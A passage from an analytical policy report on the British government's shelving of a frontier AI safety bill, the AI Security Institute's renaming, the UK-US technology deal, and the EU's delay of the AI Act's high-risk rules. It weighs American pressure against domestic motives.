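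At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan still said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) sets out his argument that Britain lacked the energy and data centers to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there anyway. The minister was now using copyright, which had helped to delay the bill in 2025, to argue that Britain did not need one.

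Lawyers were skeptical. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains a model on their work without a license, but that is different from a ban on training. In the case that came closest to testing the law, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but abandoned its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. The larger problem is that copyright law limited to training in Britain does nothing about a dangerous model that an American company trains in Texas and sells in London, and the manifesto's promise had been about companies like that.

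A few days later Narayan (2026) sounded more willing to act. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also said that no single country could deal with these challenges alone, and he compared AISI to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison only partly supports his view that expertise matters more than statutes, because an act of Parliament let the four original inspectors enter a mill without its owner's consent, while AISI has to be invited.

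That may change, because in mid-October the government added a clause to its cybersecurity bill, the other technology bill from the 2024 King's Speech, that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says ministers would get very broad discretion to inspect these companies and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have much of the legal power that the short bill was supposed to create. But ministers would decide when to demand testing, whereas the short bill would have required companies to submit their models for it. The government can fairly be said to have abandoned the promised bill, but not every attempt to give the state power over frontier developers.

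### The ten gaps

In November a Commons committee carried out the kind of gap analysis that Onwurah had asked for. Its report, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November under Byrne's chairmanship. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party. They found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps, which fall into four areas:

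- **Standards.** The law does not define which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
- **Information.** The government has no statutory right of access to models, and nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release or report incidents.
- **Control.** There are too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release. The government cannot restrict or halt a deployment, and safeguards are weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download.
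- **Remedies.** People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to get redress, and whistleblowers lack protection.

The short bill of 2024 would have closed the gap on access to models and helped AISI check companies' safety claims, but it would have done little about most of the other gaps. Demand for legislation persisted after two years of delay, and MPs were now asking for much more than Labour had promised.

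The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. The committee also conceded the main difficulty with any British law, which is that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

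### Reynolds's argument about access

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made that difficulty his main argument on 6 December. In a BBC interview he rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and said that independent testing before release should not be legally required. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his concern that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

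The argument is roughly that the companies that matter are abroad and can choose not to offer their models in Britain. If they withheld them, the race between the United States and China would continue, so the risks would remain. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports the further point that Britain would lose tools it needs to defend itself against those risks. Reynolds therefore wanted an international agreement, which Burnham planned to pursue through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

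Not everyone in the British state agreed about testing. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had said the day before that independent evaluation should become an established requirement for advanced AI, and compared it to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Foreign carmakers and drug companies already follow British rules on the products they sell there.

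Byrne and Reynolds disagree about how much the companies want the British market. If the government insisted on compliance and a company refused, the company would lose its British customers and British firms would go without tools their competitors had. Meta and Apple held back AI products from the EU in 2024, which gives some support to Reynolds's fear that companies would leave Britain, since the EU is a much larger market. But Meta and Apple were delaying particular products, not leaving the EU.

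The debate also tends to conflate two kinds of access. One is British businesses' access to models already on sale. Byrne's point applies well here, because the companies stand to lose sales. The other is AISI's access to unreleased models, which companies grant voluntarily and can withdraw without losing customers. Narayan's warning in July concerned AISI's access, while Reynolds was also talking about models on sale. A law that made testing a condition of sale would connect the two, because a company that refused the tests would lose its British customers.

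According to Narayan, AISI already tests all the core frontier models of the three leading companies it works with, so a duty to continue would add little work. A company that left Britain over the duty would have to object to the obligation itself, perhaps because other countries might copy it or because the next British law might include a power to block releases. Such objections are realistic, but in the remarks Constantin quotes, Reynolds described a possibility, not a threat that a company had made. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the clause in the cybersecurity bill, because if a legal power to test foreign companies' models could drive those companies away, the government was already taking that risk.

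### Would another US president have made a difference?

Britain has ended up with voluntary testing and no binding duty on developers, almost exactly as the supplier-dependence account predicts. Lobbying by British companies is a poor explanation, because a duty limited to a few frontier developers would have cost nearly all of them nothing. US pressure is a better explanation, since the rule would have applied mainly to American firms.

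There is a good case that dependence would have stopped the bill whoever was in the White House. The leading companies were also American under Biden, when AISI reportedly had trouble getting some of their models. Neither Narayan's argument in July 2026 nor Reynolds's in December relies on anything particular to Trump. The refusal also continued after Burnham replaced Starmer, but Trump was president throughout, so this shows only that the refusal did not depend on Starmer's growth agenda.

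Labour already knew about the dependence when it promised the bill, which weakens that case. The companies' location did not change between July 2024 and February 2025, and Kyle was still promoting the bill during that time, so location cannot by itself explain why ministers changed their minds. Sources in early 2025 also talked about Trump and investment, not about losing access to models. The access argument became prominent in 2026, when models had become far more useful, especially for finding and fixing security flaws, and losing them would have done much more harm.

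The election also strengthened the case against the British bill. While Biden's reporting rules were in force, a British testing duty would have added a second government's requirements to those the companies already followed. After Trump revoked the order, the same duty would have made Britain an exception, and Reynolds's claim that no country could pass such a law alone became much more persuasive. Britain's dependence on American suppliers also became a stronger reason not to regulate them, because their own government had just stopped doing so.

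If Kamala Harris had won, the short bill would probably have reached Parliament in 2025. It might well have been late, because the draft seems to have been unfinished and the government was already nervous about growth before the US election. What would have happened by late 2026 is less certain. Because the models are so valuable and nearly all foreign, a British minister might have made Reynolds's argument under a Democratic president too, although that would have been harder if American law had still required the companies to report their tests.

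## Britain's growth plan, renamed safety institute and technology deal with Washington

While the frontier AI bill was being delayed, the British government published an AI growth plan, removed "safety" from its AI testing body's name and signed a technology agreement with the Trump administration. The agreement is the most promising place to look for an explicit exchange with Washington, because negotiators usually write down what they want.

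### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Peter Kyle commissioned the plan on 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech that left out the AI bill and more than three months before the US vote. He chose Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, to lead it. The UK government's announcement, *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, does not mention safety. It describes Clifford's task as looking for ways to raise productivity, improve public services and build an AI industry that could compete abroad, with a report due in September.

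Ministers published the result, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. In the foreword, Kyle warned that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China. Clifford's recommendations for growth included:

- at least 20 times as much public computing power for AI research by 2030;
- "AI Growth Zones", where data centers would get planning approval and electricity faster;
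- a headhunting team to bring a few elite researchers to Britain;
- annual reports from every regulator on how it had enabled AI innovation.

Clifford suggested that, if regulators still held AI back, ministers consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license pilot products even if a sector's own rules forbade them.

On safety, Clifford wanted the government to keep expanding AISI and to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. Any regulation, he said, should make it a top priority to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. He also counted the London offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among Britain's strengths, and wanted Britain to be the best state partner for companies building frontier AI. Kanishka Narayan later argued against legislation on the ground that AISI's good relations with these companies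 were working. Clifford had already made a milder form of that argument in a government paper before Trump took office, which is some support for supplier dependence as an explanation.

In its response the same day, the UK government agreed to the recommendation on AISI. It also promised to consult on legislation covering the critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models, and said it intended to make AISI a statutory body. The timeline was spring 2025.

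The growth agenda was Labour's own. Kyle set its terms before Americans voted, and the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) called it a "marked move" from the previous Conservative government's approach. The plan was published about four months after Clifford's deadline, so the election could have influenced its final wording but is unlikely to have changed its purpose.

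The response also helps to date the change of mind about the frontier bill. On 13 January, nearly ten weeks after Trump's victory, ministers were still promising legislation in writing, in the same package as their growth plan. By the end of February the science minister had told MPs that there was no bill. So neither the growth agenda nor Trump's victory had been enough to make ministers drop the promise in public. Whatever changed their minds probably happened in the weeks after 13 January, which included the inauguration, DeepSeek's release of R1 and the Paris summit.

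### A new name for AISI

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons technology committee.

| Area of work | What Kyle announced |
|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | Outside AISI's focus; other programs in Kyle's department deal with bias |
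| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Kept, with closer links to defense and intelligence bodies |
| Loss of human control over AI | Kept |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Open models and models from any country | AISI to take a leading role in testing them |

The government was inconsistent about how much this changed. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change", but the same release ruled out a focus on bias. Kyle then told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on. Yet a month earlier Clifford had listed "societal resilience" among AISI's areas of research, which suggests a wider remit than security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace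 Institute told Fortune (2025) that the government risked failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through AISI.

Fortune also asked AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, why the institute no longer focused on AI getting out of control. The question was fair, because the press release listed only weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Kyle answered it in his letter, citing the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. He wrote that Britain could not ignore this.

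### Was the name meant for Washington?

Axios (2025), which broke the news of the renaming, reported it alongside the Trump administration's move away from safety and Vance's remark in Paris about "hand-wringing". Birtwistle, quoted by UKAuthority, connected the renaming to the refusal to sign the Paris declaration. The AI Now Institute saw a turn toward using frontier AI in defense and national security.

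The emphasis on speech and bias is the best evidence that Britain had an American audience in mind. AISI tested models and had no power over what anyone said, yet Kyle told both Onwurah and Parliament that it would not deal with freedom of speech. The disclaimer makes more sense as an answer to American conservatives, who often accuse AI safety bodies of censorship. Vance had said in Paris that AI must stay free of ideological bias. Kyle's statement to Parliament also praised US companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously".

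However, Britain wasn't copying an American decision. Three and a half months after Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the Trump administration planned to keep the word in the name of its own institute. The administration eventually chose "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". British ministers may have guessed that dropping the word would please Washington, but the Americans are very unlikely to have demanded it when they were still considering the word for their own institute months later.

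The release of DeepSeek's R1, an open Chinese model, is another plausible reason for the change, unrelated to Trump. On 24 February, five weeks after the release, Kyle said he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He did not name DeepSeek, but AISI had mostly tested American models by agreement, and testing models like R1 was an obvious new task.

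Some critics wanted a much bigger change. Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that Britain should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. She complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow AI risk, which would be a strange complaint if the government were abandoning frontier safety.

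The same press release announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. Anthropic also promised to keep working with AISI on evaluations, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that government agencies would use its assistant, Claude. Britain wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. It already needed Anthropic's permission to test the company's models, and now it also wanted Anthropic as a partner, which gave it another reason to avoid a quarrel. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic asked for the new name or for lighter rules.

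### Money and capacity

In October 2026, 20 months after the renaming, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, more than the £100 million behind its original taskforce. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gave a figure of £500 million from the same budget, on top of £200 million in the previous spending review. But that money also pays for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and it probably includes the £120 million. These sums may cover different numbers of years, so they are better evidence that funding rose than of how much it rose. A proper comparison would also need AISI's annual budget and staff numbers at the time of the renaming.

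The October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which would use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic were to provide the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab would largely use American models, although Narayan said in the same announcement that Britain must not rely entirely on technology built overseas.

AISI also kept researching frontier AI. The Prime Minister's Office said AISI had briefed Andy Burnham on the growing risks, and Burnham warned of a point where AI could improve itself without human direction. Fortune had raised the concern that AISI was dropping work on this loss-of-control problem.

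The later funding is weak evidence about Kyle's motives in February 2025. Britain had a new prime minister by the time of the pledge, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the money to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Still, the funding rules out the idea that the renaming began a wind-down.

On frontier risk, the renaming was mostly a change of tone. AISI stopped working on bias and discrimination, a loss for people who cared about those harms, but kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. "Narrowing toward frontier risk" roughly describes the change, except for the new crime team, since criminals do not need the most capable models to commit fraud or make abuse images. AISI suffered a bigger setback when ministers did not carry out their January 2025 plan to put it on a statutory footing.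 A testing body with legal powers would have been stronger, even with "security" in its name, than one that kept "safety" but had to ask companies for access.

### What the technology deal contained

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025. The deal's text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. It is not legally binding and does not commit either government to any spending.

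The two sides mostly offered each other the same things. Their science agencies would run joint AI research programs and share computing power, and both governments would promote exports of chips, data centers and models, but the United States had far more of these to export. According to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026), American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and CoreWeave promised a combined £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in British AI infrastructure. Britain could offer sites, customers and the planning help that Clifford had recommended. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) describes a strong wish to outpace China as a motive for the deal, and both countries had that motive before Trump's election.

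Two passages of the technology deal concern AI policy. In one, the governments say they intend to collaborate on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". In the other, AISI and its American counterpart agree to work on standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff.

The phrase "pro-innovation" is weak evidence of an implied British promise not to regulate, because Britain had used the term for years and it appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The negotiators wrote down the particular regulatory changes they wanted, such as targets of two years for reviewing a nuclear reactor design and one year for licensing a site. They set no such target for AI and named no British AI rule to remove. The passage on AISI is also hard to reconcile with the view that Washington wanted Britain to stop testing frontier models, because the Trump administration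 agreed to help with the testing.

The technology deal's key condition, near the end of the text, was that it would take effect "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade deal that the two countries had agreed in May 2025. American demands in those talks were more specific. In *U.S.-UK Reach Historic Trade Deal*, the US trade representative's office said it was disappointed that Britain would not fully address its Digital Services Tax and that the tax "should be removed promptly". Britain charges this 2 percent tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. The first Trump administration had already threatened tariffs over it in 2020.

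### The American suspension

In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology deal. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* reports that British officials confirmed the pause, and cites a New York Times report that Britain's online safety rules, digital tax and food safety restrictions had frustrated US officials. An American statement quoted in China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) invoked the section of the deal that contains the trade condition. British ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax.

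This is far stronger evidence of coercion, by the tests that Simmons and colleagues set, than anything from Paris or Brussels, because it shows who applied the pressure, which policies they wanted changed and what they withheld. The International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* offers two explanations for why Washington tied technology to other disputes. Britain may have had little to offer on technology, or the Americans may have wanted to force concessions in several sectors at once.

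None of the reported complaints was about frontier AI. The closest was about online safety law, which covers some chatbots but does not require anyone to test a powerful model for dangerous capabilities.

### A partial revival

Talks tentatively restarted in February 2026. Christy, summarizing a Financial Times report for Reuters, says they began with civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. Martuscelli (2026) reports in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* that in June Kyle, by then business secretary, still thought well enough of the deal to suggest a similar partnership with the EU.

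Washington renewed its pressure that summer, threatening 100 percent tariffs and saying this was "not a bluff". Britain then signaled in August that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood adds that the government was considering replacing the tax once a global solution existed, and that Starmer had almost cut it earlier in return for lower tariffs.

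In September the two countries made separate agreements on specific subjects. One combined their work on AI, computing and fusion (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy*, 2026). Another linked their defense ministries' AI units and included the protection of critical infrastructure (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). By late October, according to Kirkwood, the main deal had only partly revived, the disputes over the tax and online safety remained unresolved, and companies had abandoned some of the promised investment.

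### Did Britain trade away frontier rules?

No known text or official account shows the United States asking Britain to drop a rule on frontier AI, or Britain offering to drop one. The explicit bargaining was about tax, online safety and food. By August 2026, after a direct tariff threat, Britain had signaled some flexibility on the tax but had not repealed it.

The absence of frontier testing from the list of American complaints is limited evidence against American influence. By September 2025 Britain had no frontier law and no published bill, so American negotiators had nothing to object to. If ministers had introduced the short bill before Christmas 2024, as they had planned, the Americans might well have complained about it too. The omission could mean either that Washington did not mind frontier testing or that the British government had already removed the grounds for complaint.

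British officials also appear to have tried to reassure Washington before it complained. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before Burnham became prime minister, diplomats told Trump officials he would not target US technology companies. At a US-led summit in 2026, Britain, Germany, Japan and India were among nearly three dozen economies that signed a statement endorsing a "pro-growth, pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation, according to Britain News' *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*. Neither step repealed anything, but such assurances would make it awkward for the government to introduce a new duty on American AI companies soon afterwards.

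Repealing the digital tax would give up revenue and be an obvious concession to Washington. Shelving an unpublished bill was much easier for ministers, and they could do it without any American having to ask. If the election influenced British frontier policy, it probably did so because ministers anticipated what Washington wanted, which would leave little evidence in a trade agreement.

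## The delay of the EU's high-risk AI rules

The EU had to amend the AI Act in public to delay its high-risk rules, while Britain could shelve a frontier AI bill it had never published. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to start, and postponed all the high-risk duties by at least a year. It followed months of US tariff threats over European technology rules. The Americans mostly attacked other laws, whereas European companies and politicians had asked for a pause in the AI Act itself.

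### What the law changed

The Act's high-risk category covers listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and duties for products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, which are delays of 16 and 12 months according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

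The delay can have a lasting effect. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new start date, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The Act already included this exemption, but companies now have 12 to 16 more months to qualify for it. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Many software products change too often for that, so the exemption is probably more useful to makers of equipment that rarely changes.

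The law also loosened some smaller duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account, traces each one through the negotiations:

- Companies that develop or use AI now have to support their staff's understanding of it, but no longer have to ensure a particular level. The Commission wanted to drop the duty altogether, and Parliament kept it in this weaker form.
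- Mid-sized companies get privileges that the Act had reserved for small ones, including simpler technical documents and lower maximum fines.
- Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission has to write the equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.
- Developers whose image, audio, video or text generators were on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as AI-generated.

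The Act became stricter in two respects. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks the ban if it built the system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban can therefore apply to general image generators as well as "nudifier" apps.

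The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, also gained power. It now has sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and can inspect companies and fine them. Many of the companies affected are American, so a law written to please the US government would be unlikely to include this change. But companies tend to prefer one regulator to 27, so the change was not purely a burden on them.

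### From the proposal to the final text

The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025 as part of a package that also covered privacy law and cookie banners. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the package as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. Agence Europe reported that the Commission presented the AI changes as minor because it was anxious not to appear to be unravelling its flagship law.

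Under the proposal, the duties would have begun six months (for listed uses) or 12 months (for products) after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. The duties for listed uses would have begun by 2 December 2027 at the latest, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, whose credit checks can count as high-risk. Parliament and the member states rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

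Parliament and the Council settled their negotiating positions in March 2026, and both added a ban on sexual deepfakes that the Commission had not proposed. They expected to reach a deal in late April, but Mondaq reports that they still disagreed about AI in regulated products. Parliament wanted to move all of these products out of the Act's direct scope and into the laws for each sector. Germany has a large machine-building industry, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed to exempt industrial AI. The final compromise moved only machinery out of the Act's direct scope.

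The negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed the text a week later (Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (the European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

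*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow and digital rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought itself time.

### The missing standards

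The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. For example, a system has to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, but the Act doesn't specify how accurate it must be or how a company should prove it. European standards bodies are supposed to set these details in technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to interpret the requirements itself and risk a regulator disagreeing later.

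On 11 November 2025, Virkkunen, the digital commissioner, said that the standards did not exist yet and had to be ready a year before the next phase of the Act (quoted in Euronews, 2025). That phase was due to start in August 2026, so the standards were already three months late.

The recitals of the European Union regulation, which set out its official reasons, attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in creating national authorities to enforce the rules. According to the recitals, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason.

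A law can apply without technical standards, and the EU could have chosen a shorter delay or enforced the duties leniently at first. Legislators also fixed the new dates regardless of when the standards arrive, which suggests they wanted more than time to finish the standards. But European standards bodies and governments had missed their own deadlines, which created a real practical problem that had nothing to do with the US election.

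### European demands for delay

European companies asked for a pause well before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025, companies including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, called on Brussels to "stop the clock" for two years. Euronews (2025) reported in September that businesses wanted the time to prepare and to let the EU simplify the rules further. Mario Draghi, whose competitiveness report had criticized the Act a year earlier, had also just suggested a pause. A Commission official replied that the coming package would not completely overhaul the Act, which left room for a delay.

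Some of the firms behind these demands had reason to worry about the high-risk duties in particular. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) describes complaints from industries including banking and energy. Banks and energy companies mostly use AI that others have built, so these duties affect them far more than rules for model developers would.

Governments also supported changing the rules. On 7 November, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that officials were considering changes and referred to "concerns from the industry and from our member states" (Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025)). On 18 November, the day before the proposal, France and Germany backed simpler digital rules at a summit in Berlin. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he hoped for "a big bold step in the right direction"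 (Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025)).

The Berlin summit was about digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to control its own technology and rely less on foreign suppliers. France and Germany had made a similar argument against rules for foundation models in 2023. They wanted lighter rules so that European firms could compete with American ones, and they would have had that motive under any US president.

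The wider simplification program also predates the US vote. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final adoption, traces the program to October 2024, when EU leaders asked for action on the reports by Draghi and by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. Between February 2025 and June 2026, the Commission proposed ten simplification packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals, defense and cars. An AI delay would have fitted this program whoever had won the US election, although the leaders' request did not require one.

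### What Washington asked for

US pressure on European digital rules was public, repeated and backed by tariffs. The main targets were digital taxes and the EU's two laws on online platforms: the Digital Services Act, which Vance had criticized in Paris, and the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from abusing their dominance.

| Date | US action | Measures named or described |
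|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | White House memorandum and fact sheet | Digital taxes, content moderation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act |
| 21 August 2025 | Joint trade statement with the EU | Network usage fees and customs duties on electronic transmissions; several environmental and corporate laws |
| 25 August 2025 | Tariff threat by Trump on social media | Digital taxes, digital services laws and digital markets rules |
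| 24 November 2025 | Visit by US trade officials to Brussels | The Digital Markets Act "and similar regulations" |

Trump's February memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025), threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that unfairly burden American companies. It ordered officials to look for such measures and investigate whether European or British rules led US companies to restrict speech. It does not mention AI. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (White House, 2025), names the two platform laws but not the AI Act.

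The memorandum's wording was still broad enough to worry officials responsible for the AI Act. It covered any foreign policy that undermines the competitiveness of US companies, which could include the AI Act. Trump's August post was just as broad. Butler (2025) reports that Trump described digital taxes, services laws and markets rules as designed to harm American technology. The Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes* quotes more of the post, in which Trump warned every country with digital "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" that it faced substantial tariffs unless it removed them.

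American politicians who gave examples cited the same kind of law. A letter to Trump dated 30 July 2025, published by the Office of Rep. LaHood (2025), urged him to hold the EU to its promises on digital trade. It named the Digital Markets Act and a planned EU space law as examples of discrimination.

The August trade statement, the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), records what the two sides had agreed. The EU promised to address American complaints about its deforestation law and to apply its carbon tariff more flexibly. It also promised to propose changes to a directive that makes large companies check their suppliers for environmental and human rights abuses. On digital matters, it ruled out network usage fees, which would make websites that generate heavy traffic pay telecoms operators. Both sides promised not to charge customs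 duties on electronic transmissions.

The statement does not mention the AI Act. The EU committed to tackling "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase vague enough that it could include the Act. But the negotiators listed several other prominent European laws by name, so embarrassment alone does not easily explain the AI Act's omission. In the only passage about AI, the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

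The US made its most explicit offer on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the delay, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met European trade ministers in Brussels. The EU badly wanted relief from the 50 percent US tariff on its steel and aluminum. Corlin (2025), in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, reports that Lutnick made this relief conditional on softer digital rules. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* confirms the offer and says he urged the EU to take a "balanced approach". In an interview quoted by Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025), Lutnick promised "a cool steel and aluminum deal" in exchange for rolling back the rules.

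*US administration presses EU for big-tech* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that Greer singled out the Digital Markets Act and similar laws, complaining that their thresholds caught almost only American companies and that enforcement was aggressive. Virkkunen defended the two platform laws in reply. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, said that the digital rulebook "is not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

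This is a well-documented attempt at coercion under the tests that Simmons and colleagues set. Lutnick and Greer pressed for changes to platform rules and used the steel tariff as leverage. None of that evidence concerns the duties on high-risk AI, which the Commission had already proposed to delay.

### Reporting from inside the Commission

The best evidence of American influence on the delay comes from an anonymous senior EU official, who told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about changes to the Act and to other technology laws. The newspaper published this on 7 November 2025, 12 days before the proposal, in an article about a draft. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), which reprints the article, also says the EU faced "intense pressure" from large technology companies and the US government.

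This is more evidence than anyone has produced for the liability directive. A senior official acknowledged that the two governments had discussed the AI Act, and had little reason to invent the discussions. But "engaging" might mean anything from explaining the plans to negotiating over them. The official did not say which parts of the Act the Americans wanted to change, and Washington had reasons to care more about the rules for the most powerful models, which fall mainly on US companies.

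The same article also cites European motives, including pressure from European groups and the wish to compete with the United States and China. It describes officials as wary of anything that might provoke Trump, who could start a trade war or cut off intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. European governments depended on Washington for far more than AI models, so they had good reason to anticipate its wishes even without a specific demand.

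The article also contains a little evidence for supplier dependence. Meta and other companies had warned that European AI rules might cut the continent off from the most advanced services. As in Britain, this warning could have influenced governments under any US president. But it applies less well to high-risk duties than to rules for models, because a company could keep selling a model in Europe without offering it for hiring or credit decisions.

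Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, did not deny that the Americans had complained. He said that the EU listened to concerns but that a third country could not decide its laws. As with the liability directive, this denial of outside control is weak evidence. Many observers did not believe the Commission was acting freely. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) had already reported in March that politicians who helped write the Act feared the Commission would bend to US companies and the Trump administration. When the proposal came out, Ara connected it to Trump's tariff threats. These reports show that the pressure existed, but not that it changed the Commission's decision.

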